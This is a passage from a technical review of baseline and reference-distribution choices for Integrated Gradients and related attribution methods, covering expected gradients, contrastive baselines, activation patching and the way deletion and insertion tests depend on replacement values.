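| Training data | It has the value found in the same place in another real image | Distances depend on which images are in the dataset |

Blurring at a fixed strength produces only one reference for each photograph. To get a distribution, the user has to choose a range of strengths.

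The Distill article gives a theoretical reason for preferring to draw baselines from the training data. Supervised learning already assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so using that distribution requires no new model of the pixels. Each training example also keeps the relationships between its pixels, which independent noise destroys.

Expected gradients draws its references from the training data independently of the input. If the photograph shows a beach, the reference for a pixel of sky may come from a forest or a kitchen, even though the rest of the beach photograph would allow a much better guess at that pixel if it were missing. The references therefore represent what someone would expect before seeing any of the photograph, rather than after seeing all of it except one pixel.

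### The link to SmoothGrad

With Gaussian noise around the input, expected gradients resembles SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The Distill article derives the link by writing each reference as $x' = x + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Then $x - x' = -\epsilon$, and the blend is

$$x' + \alpha(x - x') = x + \epsilon - \alpha\epsilon = x + (1 - \alpha)\epsilon$$

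Substituting both into the sampling formula with $k$ draws gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(-\epsilon_i^{j}\right) \frac{\partial F\big(x + (1 - \alpha^j)\epsilon^{j}\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input is

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(x_i + \epsilon_i^{j}\right) \frac{\partial F\big(x + \epsilon^{j}\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

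Expected gradients still differs from SmoothGrad in two ways. It multiplies the gradient by the negative of the noise (the Distill article omits the minus sign), while SmoothGrad multiplies it by the noisy copy of the input. It also takes the gradient at a random point between the noisy copy and the input, while SmoothGrad always takes it at the noisy copy, where $\alpha = 0$.

The article calls the two methods "quite similar", but the first difference can change the ranking completely. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, SmoothGrad gives each feature about $w_i x_i$, while expected gradients gives each feature about 0 because the noise averages out. Completeness requires the expected gradients attributions to sum to 0, since the average output over the noisy copies equals the output at the input.

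For a smooth nonlinear function and a small amount of noise, expected gradients with these references is approximately

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}$$

This measures the output's curvature rather than its slope, so a feature with a large, steady effect can rank at the bottom by absolute value. The cancellation is not exact in the Distill article because it keeps the noisy pixels within the valid range, which limits the noise near black and white.

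The article also suggests, but does not test, an explanation for why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one and ignore the others. Independent noise breaks this pattern, which may force the network to use the whole group.

### Early experiments

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on synthetic data with 60 features, some of them in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. They used 18 metrics, each of which measures the effect on the model of keeping or removing features in order of attribution. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, but the margins were small. On one typical metric it scored 3.731, compared with 3.667 for IG and 0.033 for random attributions.

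Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007 for this result. That calculation treats the 18 scores as independent trials, although they all evaluate the same attributions on the same dataset. The small margins are unsurprising because the label was a linear function of features with a mean of zero, so a model that had learned it well would get nearly the same attributions from the training data as from a baseline of zeros.

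Most of the paper is about using attributions during training. Erion and colleagues penalised networks for undesirable attributions, such as ones that differed greatly between neighbouring pixels. One reference per example was enough at each training step, because the errors averaged out over many steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the penalty more than doubled accuracy when the test images were very noisy, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. In another experiment, networks trained on data from only 100 patients predicted who would survive the next ten years. A penalty that concentrated the attributions on a few features made these predictions more accurate.

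These experiments compared expected gradients mainly with penalties on plain gradients or on the network's weights. They show that expected gradients is useful for training, but not that it ranks a trained network's features better than IG with a well-chosen baseline.

### Averaged background events in particle physics

In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (December 2024), Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues compared averaging over reference inputs with using a zero vector as the baseline, on simulated particle collisions. They trained a network to distinguish collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks from background events, which came from ten known processes that leave similar traces in a detector. The features were physical quantities such as momenta, masses and the distances between particles.

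Bardhan and colleagues object to using a zero vector as the baseline. Some features can never be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction, and no real collision has zeros everywhere. They instead drew about 20 events from each background process, 200 in total, and averaged IG over these baselines for 5,000 signal events. A second version gave more weight to processes that occur more often in the collider.

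The sum of the momenta perpendicular to the beam ranked first with all three baselines. The top features with the zero vector did not include the momentum of the detected lepton or the missing energy, both of which the researchers expected to be high in signal events. The masses of the particle jets, which hardly distinguish signal from background, ranked in the top five with the zero vector and the unweighted average but much lower with the weighted average.

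Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. Rankings from both background averages gave higher accuracy than rankings from the zero vector until the networks had about 15 features. The weighted average did only slightly better than the unweighted one.

Retraining shows which features are useful for the task, but the original network may have used others. When the researchers instead removed features from the original network's input, they found no clear pattern, and they attribute this to overlapping information among the features. They did not try a single average background event as the baseline, so the improvement could come from using realistic events of one chosen class, with averaging adding little.

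### When an average hides disagreement

Averaging attributions over several baselines can hide disagreement between them. In the earlier product example, $f = ab$ with the input (2, 3), two of the baselines gave attributions of (4, 2) and (1.5, 4.5). Their average, (2.75, 3.25), puts $b$ ahead by only 0.5, although the first baseline puts $a$ ahead by 2 and the second puts $b$ ahead by 3.

Averaging can hide more when a feature's attributions have opposite signs. A feature that gets +4 from half the references and −4 from the other half averages 0, so it ranks last by absolute value even if it ranks first for every individual reference.

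The averaged attributions correctly explain how the model's output for the input differs from its average output over the references, but they don't show whether the feature ranking depends on the reference. Reporting the spread of the attributions across references would show this. Measuring that spread requires a full run of IG for each reference, because the single draws in expected gradients also vary with their position on the line between the reference and the input.

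Several methods give some references more weight than others. Hentschel, for example, favours real examples with predictions close to neutral. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) weights each baseline by how well its ranking does on a removal test. The test counts how many top-ranked pixels must be masked to halve the network's score, and the weight is inversely proportional to that number. If one baseline requires masking 1,000 pixels and another 3,000, the baselines get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

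The attributions then add up to the output minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs. Because the weights differ between photographs, each photograph's output is compared with a differently weighted average.

Tran and colleagues used six baselines: a black image, a white image, two plain images with colours taken from the photograph, and two noise images. Across seven image classifiers, weighting improved the average deletion score from 0.058 to 0.043 (lower is better). The average overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the object's outline rose from 0.407 to 0.455. The weighted method took 3.45 seconds per image, about 5.7 times as long as an equal average.

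The deletion score is weak evidence here because it measures almost the same property that determines the weights. The overlap score avoids this problem, but it measures agreement with a person's outline of the object. A network may use other parts of the image. The equal average in this comparison also used the six artificial baselines, so the experiment does not show whether weighting would improve on expected gradients with training photographs.

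*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes Shapley Integrated Gradients, which constructs the references from the input itself. The method divides a photograph into patches, pastes a random selection of them onto a default image, and averages IG over many such mixtures to approximate the Shapley value. The user still has to choose the default image, and any patch that a mixture shares with the photograph gets zero attribution from that mixture.

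The sampling procedure also seems to depart from the Shapley value, which gives every number of included patches the same total weight. The published algorithm favours the smallest and largest numbers. With 12 patches, about 89% of its references would be either the default image or the photograph with only one patch missing.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on small grid-world tasks, where they could compute exact Shapley values. Its rankings were closer to the exact Shapley rankings than those from a random, zero or mean baseline. But in a removal test on 500 ImageNet photographs, its results were close to those of the zero and mean baselines.

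### A distribution is also a choice

The Distill article asks whether averaging has "simply postponed the problem", since the user now has to choose a distribution instead of a baseline. It proposes using the training data as the distribution, which removes that choice but makes the feature ranking depend on how the data was collected.

In the earlier lending example, where the log-odds are $2a + b - 10$ for income $a$ and savings $b$, the choice of reference inputs can change which feature ranks first. Suppose the two scores are spread as before and independent of each other. For an applicant with $a = 3$ and $b = 9$, averaging over all applicants gives attributions of 2 for income and 3 for savings. But a lender may have kept records only for the applicants that the model would approve. Their average scores are about 2.44 and 8.56, so averaging over them gives the same applicant attributions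 of about 1.1 for income and 0.4 for savings, and income ranks first.

A distribution can also be wrong for the question even when the data are representative. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) considers how to explain a change in a forecast between runs. If the only baseline is the first run's inputs, the attributions add up to exactly that change. If the baselines come from a broader distribution, the attributions add up to the difference between the new forecast and the average forecast over that distribution. For example, if predicted losses rose from 4% to 5% but the average over the references is 4.5%, the attributions add up to 0.5 percentage points, only half of the increase.

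### Unrelated references and unreal blends

With real references, each line starts from a realistic input, but the Distill article acknowledges that the blends in between still lie outside the training distribution. Averaging can cancel errors that vary randomly from line to line, but not a bias that most of the lines share.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, raise this problem for medical images. A random training image usually shows a different patient, so blending it with the input produces implausible anatomy. The problem is worst when the disease is only a subtle change in normal tissue. They propose generating a healthy version of the patient's own image as the baseline, and they also average over several such versions. The blends are then more likely to be realistic, if the generator changes only what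 the disease changed.

Unrelated references can also affect the attributions of a photograph's background. Two random photographs differ almost everywhere, so nearly every background pixel changes value along the path between them and accumulates gradients. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), report that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background. Their evidence is a set of attribution maps, which show that the background has high attributions but not that the network ignores it. A network could, for instance, recognise a bird partly by the branch it sits on.

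Their own measurements are more favourable to expected gradients. On the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, its insertion score was 0.443 with the classifier VGG-16 and 0.526 with ResNet-34. IG with a black baseline scored 0.425 and 0.489. (Higher is better.)

Yang and colleagues improve on both by grouping training photographs that produce similar network outputs and drawing references from the group that contains the input. The insertion scores rise to 0.487 and 0.547. In a further test with ResNet-34, five of these references did better than 20 drawn from the whole training set.

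One argument for using nearby references relies on a function of two features that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives attributions of (2.5, 3.5) for the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) for the input (4, 4). The ranking reverses, although the slopes are 3 and 1 at both inputs. A baseline in the same region as the input, with equal values for both features, gives attributions in the ratio 3 to 1 in both cases.

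That result is the same as ranking by the gradient when the two features travel equal distances, so it risks bringing back saturation. References with outputs similar to the input's also leave little difference in output to attribute to the features. Yang and colleagues reply that a large enough set of nearby photographs will still contain very different pixel values. Their scores suggest that this works for ImageNet, but the method groups photographs only by their outputs, which doesn't guarantee that their pixels differ.

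*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) focuses on causal relationships between features. Along the straight line from baseline to input, each feature moves towards its final value independently of the others, even if one causes another. If one gene switches on a second gene and a model uses only the second, expected gradients gives the first gene an attribution of zero. The paper's causal version credits the first gene for its effect on the second, using a causal graph that the user supplies and a model that predicts each feature from its causes.

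On synthetic data with known causes, the single-baseline version's rankings matched the true causal effects best among the methods Michiels and colleagues compared. This is useful for finding which gene drives a disease. But it breaks the dummy axiom, so it could mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses. The method also still evaluates the network at points on the straight line, so it changes how credit is divided among features without making the blends more realistic.

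### How many samples it takes

Random sampling adds an error that a fixed baseline does not have. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The Distill article found that, with the same number of gradient computations, expected gradients was further from satisfying completeness than IG. It does not settle whether this larger error is acceptable in exchange for avoiding a baseline that ignores pixels of one colour.

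Averaging over many references can take only modest computation. Erion and colleagues compared smaller samples with all 1,000 available references in their synthetic data, and the attributions had largely settled after 100 to 200 draws, which is comparable to the number of steps IG usually needs with one baseline. However, the data had only 60 features, and features with nearly equal attributions need more draws before their order is reliable. For a fixed number of gradient computations, it makes sense to use a new reference for every draw. Michiels and colleagues explain that one point per line works well because each feature's distance along a straight line is known exactly.

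*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) avoids random draws by taking all its baselines from the line between one starting baseline and the input. It proves that averaging over these baselines is the same as running IG once with more weight on the later parts of the line, so a sum over evenly spaced points can replace the sampling. For smooth models, doubling the number of points halves the error, while doubling the number of random draws reduces it by only about 30%.

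They also prove that, with uniform sampling, the method reduces the variance caused by noisy gradients to a third. In a linear model, however, it also halves every attribution, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attributions and the ranking does not become more stable. The faster convergence also depends on all the baselines lying on one line, which references from the training data do not.

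## The baseline as a statement of the question

According to one view, no single baseline suits every explanation, although neutral baselines and averages over training data are both meant to. An attribution explains why the model gave this output rather than another, and the baseline specifies the alternative. If two baselines rank different features first, they correspond to different questions, so both rankings can be right.

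In *The Explanation Game*, their work on Shapley values, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue for this view. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, for example, the relevant references are submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than all submissions. They want the person who needs the explanation to begin by deliberately choosing the references.

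One of their examples is a loan applicant with a high income. A model built from decision trees predicted a default risk of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts only 15% of applications. Merrick and Taly compared the applicant first with all applicants, whose average predicted risk was 0.14, and then with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05:

| Feature | Attribution relative to all applicants | Attribution relative to accepted applicants |
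|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The top two features are the same in both columns, but debt, credit score and income together go from almost nothing in the first column to about a third of the total in the second. An applicant who saw only the first column could wrongly conclude that these three features had nothing to do with the rejection.

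### Four questions about one year's temperatures

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, make the same argument with IG. They used 80 simulations of the Earth's climate from 1850 to 2100, which had the same outside influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, but different natural fluctuations. They trained a small network on 70 of the simulations to take one simulation's temperature map for a given year, with 10,512 grid points, and predict that year's global temperature averaged over all 80. To do this well, the network had to ignore fluctuations such as El Niño. Its average error on the other ten simulations was 0.068 °C.

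For one simulation's map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with four baselines:

| Baseline | Prediction at the baseline | Sum of attributions | Regions that contribute most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
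| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas are very important for explaining why 2022 was warmer than 1850–1880, but not why the prediction was above 0 °C. Many regions in the deep tropics matter only for the second question. Mamalakis and colleagues describe the task as close to linear, so the slopes probably vary little between baselines, and most of the change in the attributions comes from how far each region's temperature is from its baseline value.

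The attributions still show which temperature patterns the network gave little weight. The high latitudes warmed strongly after 1850–1880 but contributed very little, perhaps because temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide. The network also rightly gave little weight to the strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the tropical Pacific on the 2025 map.

The zero baseline is harder to defend because it corresponds to the question of why the Earth is not at 0 °C. Few climate scientists would ask that question, and it arises only because the maps use Celsius.

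Mamalakis and colleagues also ran DeepSHAP on their climate network with the same four baselines, and its maps were almost identical to IG's. In the study of depression and brain recordings, the two methods used different baselines and produced very different rankings. The climate result makes it more plausible that the baselines caused much of that difference. However, the climate network was nearly linear and had only 13 hidden neurons, so the two methods were likely to give similar results on it anyway.

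A system that never settles down has no obvious neutral state. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* examines this with the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic set of three equations for a simplified fluid. Its state approaches a butterfly-shaped set of states called the attractor and keeps moving around it. If all three variables are exactly zero, they stay at zero, but the slightest disturbance drives them away. This state also lies off the attractor, so a baseline of zeros compares each state with one the system never visits.

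The average state may never occur either, especially in systems with many variables. For weather models, the study suggests using the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another forecast from the same ensemble as the baseline, depending on what the user wants to know.

The study trained a network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, and compared its attributions with ones calculated from the true equations. It compares methods that let the user choose a baseline, such as IG, with methods that have one built in, such as gradient × input. It ran IG only with the average state as the baseline, so it does not measure how IG's rankings change with the baseline. With one exception, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the calculation for the same type of method, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the calculation for the other type. The study concludes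 that the two types answer different questions.

Attributions can be physically wrong even when the baseline makes the question clear. The network's attributions differed most from the calculated ones in the stable parts of the attractor, where its forecasts were best.

### Baselines from a rival class

Mamalakis and colleagues limit their argument to models that predict a number. They say that in classification the classes already provide the alternatives, so a single uninformative baseline should be enough. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) gives a reason to doubt this. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of why a network chose "apple" may highlight the shape, but an explanation of why it chose "apple" and not "orange" should highlight the colour.

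Explaining the apple score minus the orange score with a black baseline probably gives almost the same result as explaining the apple score alone. By linearity, the attributions for the difference are those for "apple" minus those for "orange". Blends of a black image and an apple never look like an orange, so the orange score and its gradient probably stay near zero along the whole line. Shih and colleagues found in tests that attributions from a zero baseline barely changed when they switched the rival class.

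They therefore look for a contrast baseline $x'$ that resembles the input $x$ but belongs to the rival class $c$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x - x' \rVert - \log R(x') - \log S_c(x')$$

Here $R(x')$ is the probability that the image is realistic, and $S_c(x')$ is the classifier's probability for the rival class. Without the realism term, the search could end at a slightly altered image of the apple that the classifier mislabels as an orange. Without the distance term, it could end at an orange on a different table, and the table's pixels would receive attribution too.

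GANMEX approximates this search with a generator, a network that turns an image into one of another class. The generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones and that the classifier being explained assigns to the new class. When Shih and colleagues used a separately trained network to check the class instead, randomising the weights of the classifier being explained hardly changed the attribution maps, so those maps reflected little of what that classifier had learned.

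To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, GANMEX keeps the C-shaped stroke on the left, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The attributions then fall mainly on the strokes that changed. The method can also explain mistakes. When a network misclassified a ship as an aeroplane, comparing the image with a generated ship highlighted the pointed front and the missing horizon.

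Shih and colleagues measured the effect on photographs with objects pasted onto background scenes, where each combination of object and scene was its own class. If two classes share a scene, only the object should matter, and if they share an object, only the scene should. The score is the average absolute attribution in the shared part divided by the average in the part that differs, so lower is better:

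| Baseline for IG | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the rival class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

When two classes differ only in the scene, using random images of the rival class as baselines gives most of the improvement over a baseline of zeros, and generated images add little. Even with GANMEX, pixels in the shared object get slightly more attribution on average than pixels in the scene.

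The design of this test also favours GANMEX. If the generator leaves the shared part unchanged, that part gets zero attribution, so the score is good regardless of what the classifier relies on. The generator also needs enough training images for each class, and Shih and colleagues report that the images it produced were not always high quality.

Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, use a rival class to explain classifiers of tissue slides. A pretrained network turns each patch of a slide into a vector of features, and the classifier combines these vectors to predict, for example, whether the slide contains a tumour. Vu and colleagues reject three common baselines for these vectors:

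- A vector of zeros may be unlike any real patch and may have an unintended meaning for the classifier.
- The average over the dataset often leans towards the most common class.
- Random patches may come from the same class as the slide, which leaves little contrast.

They use patches from 30 slides of the opposite class instead. They also change the quantity that IG explains, from one output to the squared distance between the classifier's logits $f$ at each blend and at the baseline:

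$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \big\lVert f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - f(x') \big\rVert^2}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2$, which does not show the direction in which the logits changed. The total is 10 whether the tumour logit rises by 3 and the other falls by 1, or the tumour logit falls by 3 and the other rises by 1. A high attribution therefore means that a patch helped to separate the model's output for the slide from its output for the baseline, but not necessarily that it raised the tumour score.

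Vu and colleagues test the method by starting with patches from the opposite class and replacing them with the slide's own patches, highest-ranked first. A ranking scores well if the classifier soon predicts the correct class. On lymph node slides with breast cancer, the new method scored 0.950 against 0.891 for IG with one classifier, but 0.965 against 0.962 with another. The gain was larger for one type of lung cancer, 0.603 against 0.396.

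Every version of IG in the comparison used the opposite-class baseline, so these gains are not evidence for that choice. Vu and colleagues report no scores for baselines of zeros or averages. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.893 in the first test, about the same as IG. The replacement values in the test also come from the opposite class, which could favour rankings that use the same kind of patch as a baseline.

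### Prompts that differ in one word

Researchers also use contrasts to study which internal features of a language model affect its output. In activation patching, as *Circuit Compositions* (2024) defines it, they replace an internal value with its counterfactual value and measure the change in the output. This counterfactual value can come from a prompt that differs from the original by one word.

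*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applies this to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal state with a small number of active features. Testing each feature separately would be slow, so researchers estimate its effect on an output $m$ from the gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{orig}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{orig}})$$

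Here $a_{\text{orig}}$ is the feature's value on the original prompt and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value on the changed one. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses a version based on IG, which takes slightly more compute but is more accurate. In this version, the baseline comes from the changed prompt. The effect has the opposite sign to an IG attribution because it measures the change from the input to the baseline, not from the baseline to the input.

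Suppose a model's score for "are" after the words "The keys" is $2p + 3v$, where $p$ signals a plural subject and $v$ signals that a verb should come next. Both features equal 2, so the score is 10. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 4 to $p$ and 6 to $v$, so $v$ ranks first. After "The key", $p$ is 0 and $v$ is still 2, so the score is 6. With these values as the baseline, $p$ gets 4 and $v$ gets 0, so $p$ ranks first.

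The second ranking shows which features make "are" score higher after "The keys" than after "The key". It gives no credit to $v$, although setting $v$ to zero would lower the score more than setting $p$ to zero. Using a changed prompt as the baseline can isolate a grammatical distinction, but the ranking then leaves out whatever the model needs for both prompts. When there is only one prompt, *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses zero in place of $a_{\text{patch}}$, so the scores measure each feature's effect relative to zero instead of relative to its value on another prompt.

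### Who chooses the question

Many users have no particular alternative in mind. A doctor looking at an attribution map may only want to know which parts of the scan the network relied on. If the software fills in a default baseline, the map explains the network's output relative to an alternative the doctor did not choose. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that users may not know when a method has a built-in reference.

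Even a user who knows which output to expect may not have a specific input in mind. A user might ask why a prediction is 15.4 °C rather than 14.1 °C, but many temperature maps could lead to a prediction of 14.1 °C. In the earlier example of $f = ab$, two baselines give rankings with different features first, although both baselines fit the question "why 6 rather than 0?" So two rankings can conflict after all if the question specifies only the outputs.

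Someone who chooses the question can also use that choice to influence the ranking. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a highly educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. They computed attributions relative to many individual references and grouped references that gave similar results. By absolute value, marital status ranked first relative to one group, capital gains relative to another, and education relative to a third. Such differences were bound to appear because the grouping was based on the attributions. But someone who wanted to emphasise one of these features could also choose a group by its attributions.

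A lender could use this freedom to hide discrimination. Suppose a model gives women lower scores, and the lender explains a woman's rejection by comparing her only with accepted women. Sex has the same value in the input and in every baseline, so it gets an attribution of zero. The explanation is correct for the question the lender chose, but a comparison with accepted men could reveal the discrimination.

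Supporters of the view reply that researchers must choose the baseline carefully and state it. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscience papers typically did not discuss it at all. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that reports attributions of this kind:

- **The question:** the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature and how the authors processed the attributions for display, and the baseline or reference distribution.
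- **The method:** how it represents missing features, the path and number of steps, which axioms it satisfies, and its numerical error and random seeds.
- **The evidence:** a check with randomised weights or data, measures of how well the attributions match the model's behaviour and how stable they are, and known weaknesses.

For a reference distribution, authors should also give its source and the number of samples. In a sample report on IG for an image classifier, the baseline is the photograph with a 30-pixel Gaussian blur. The report gives no reason for choosing a blurred image. Under the checklist, authors should state the baseline but don't have to justify it, so the lender could comply by writing "accepted women". A regulator would then at least know to ask for a comparison with accepted men.

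Sarpong and Commey also suggest steps to take before concluding that two methods disagree. Researchers should first confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare their baselines and treatment of missing features, and finally measure the numerical error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

The checklist is only a proposal. Choosing the question before computing any attributions, as Merrick and Taly recommend, would make it harder for researchers to choose a baseline just to get the ranking they want. They could also report the rankings from other reasonable baselines, so that readers can see how much the ranking depends on the baseline.

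## Tests that remove features

When several baselines seem reasonable, the usual experiment for comparing them is a removal test, which might show which one ranks features most accurately. The test replaces the features ranked highest, which should change the network's output a lot if the network relies on them. But the choice of replacement values can determine which baseline scores best.

### Deletion and insertion

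The two standard removal tests come from *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Record the network's score for the class being explained.
2. Set a fixed number of the highest-ranked pixels to zero and record the score again.
3. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking until the whole image is zero.
4. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

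The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so the area is the average score over the whole deletion. A good ranking removes the important pixels early, which makes the score fall quickly and the area small. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) ranks the pixels of an albatross photograph with IG, adding up the attributions of the three colour channels, and reports a deletion area of 0.27. The paper interprets this as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network stops recognising the bird. That would be exactly right if the score stayed at 1 and then dropped straight to 0, but a score that falls early and takes longer to reach 0 can have the same area.

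The insertion test instead starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. A good ranking should make the score rise quickly, so a larger area under the score curve is better.

Hama and colleagues explain why the two tests use different replacement values. Insertion starts from a blurred image because the network might classify an oval patch of real pixels on a plain grey background as a balloon. In deletion, blurring could make important pixels seem unimportant, because some networks recognise blurred objects well. These reasons are practical and depend on the network, but *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still follows the convention of using zeros for deletion and blurring for insertion.

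Møller and colleagues also train a second network to produce rankings with a large insertion area. Its high scores on these tests are therefore partly due to its training, although its attributions also did well on other measures.

### How the replacement value picks the winner

The earlier linear model, $f = 3a + 2b$ with the input (1, 2), shows the problem. IG ranks $b$ first with a baseline of (0, 0) and $a$ first with a baseline of (0, 1.5). The deletion test can compare these two rankings, but it gives a different answer for each replacement value:

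| Replacement values $(a, b)$ | Removed first | Output at each step | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $b$ | 7, 3, 0 | 3.25 |
| (0, 0) | $a$ | 7, 4, 0 | 3.75 |
| (0, 1.5) | $b$ | 7, 6, 3 | 5.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | $a$ | 7, 4, 3 | 4.5 |

The ranking from the zero baseline scores better when removed features are set to 0, and the ranking from the (0, 1.5) baseline scores better when they are set to (0, 1.5). The insertion test gives the same two results. The choice of replacement values therefore decides which baseline does better on either test.

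Hama and colleagues prove a general version of this for additive models, in which replacing a feature changes the output by the same amount whatever values the other features have. The best order for replacing features is then the order of these changes. IG produces these same changes as its attributions when its baseline equals the replacement values, so no other baseline can score better. The result extends to smooth increasing functions of additive models, such as logistic regression.

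When features interact, a baseline that matches the test's replacement values can score worse than one that doesn't. For the earlier function $f = \min(a, b) + 0.2b$ with the input (1, 3), IG with a zero baseline ranks $a$ first. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 1.6 to 0.6, but setting $b$ to zero lowers it to 0, so a test that replaces features with zeros favours ranking $b$ first. A baseline of (0.5, 0) gives attributions of 0.4 to $a$ and 1.2 to $b$, so it would score better on this test than the zero baseline. The test changes features one at a time, while IG changes them together, and the mismatched baseline happens to make up for that difference. Its better score therefore doesn't show that (0.5, 0) represents missing features better.

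The areas are also hard to compare across replacement values. In the table, the best order has an area of 3.25 with one replacement and 4.5 with the other, mainly because the output ends at 0 in the first case and 3 in the second. Hama and colleagues correct for this by measuring the area between the curve and a straight line joining its endpoints. With this measure, a random order scores zero on average in an additive model.

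Hama and colleagues call the choice of replacement values a "policy", which should depend on what the user wants to know. For example, a test that compares a photograph with a blurred copy may find that the classification depends on many pixels. A test that compares the same photograph with an adversarial image, which differs in only a few pixels but gets a different class, may find that the classification depends on few. Hama and colleagues consider both findings correct because each answers a different question. On this view, the user has to choose the question, and a removal test can then check how well a ranking answers it, as long as the replacement values fit that question.

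### An early comparison of baselines

The 2020 Distill article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* was one of the first works to compare baselines by removing features. It ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs using several single baselines and reference distributions, then removed the highest-ranked pixels. One version of the test replaced them with the mean and the other with blurred pixels. The article plotted how quickly the score for the correct class fell.

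Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines in both versions of the test. The blurred baseline did about as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The test and the baseline used the same blur strength, so the result fits the pattern in the linear example. The article leaves for future work whether uniform noise would do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, and whether training images would do better if it replaced them with pixels from another image.

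Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing single pixels may leave most of it in place. The article's second kind of test therefore removed a whole box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than random maps. This is probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the image, where the centre of mass of random noise also lies.

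The article gives another reason to doubt its comparison. It used 500 samples for every method, which may be unfair because a single fixed baseline needs fewer samples than a distribution to give accurate attributions.

### Eleven replacement values and many rankings

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested the effect of the replacement value on a much larger scale. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to the image classifier ResNet50 and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated this with different replacement values, 11 in all:

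- **Single colours:** zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median colour, and the photograph's own average colour.
- **Noise:** uniform or normally distributed.
- **Shuffled pixels:** moved around the whole image or only within a small area.
- **Altered frequencies:** a version of the photograph with either the strengths or the positions (phases) of its wave patterns scrambled.

The ranking of the methods under deletion changed greatly with the replacement value, so a researcher could choose a value that made a favoured method look better. The ranking was just as unstable for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

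Picard and colleagues ran every attribution method with its default settings, so they compared IG with other methods but did not compare different IG baselines. Still, if the replacement value can change the ranking of methods as different as IG and RISE, there is little reason to trust a deletion test with only one replacement value to rank two versions of IG.

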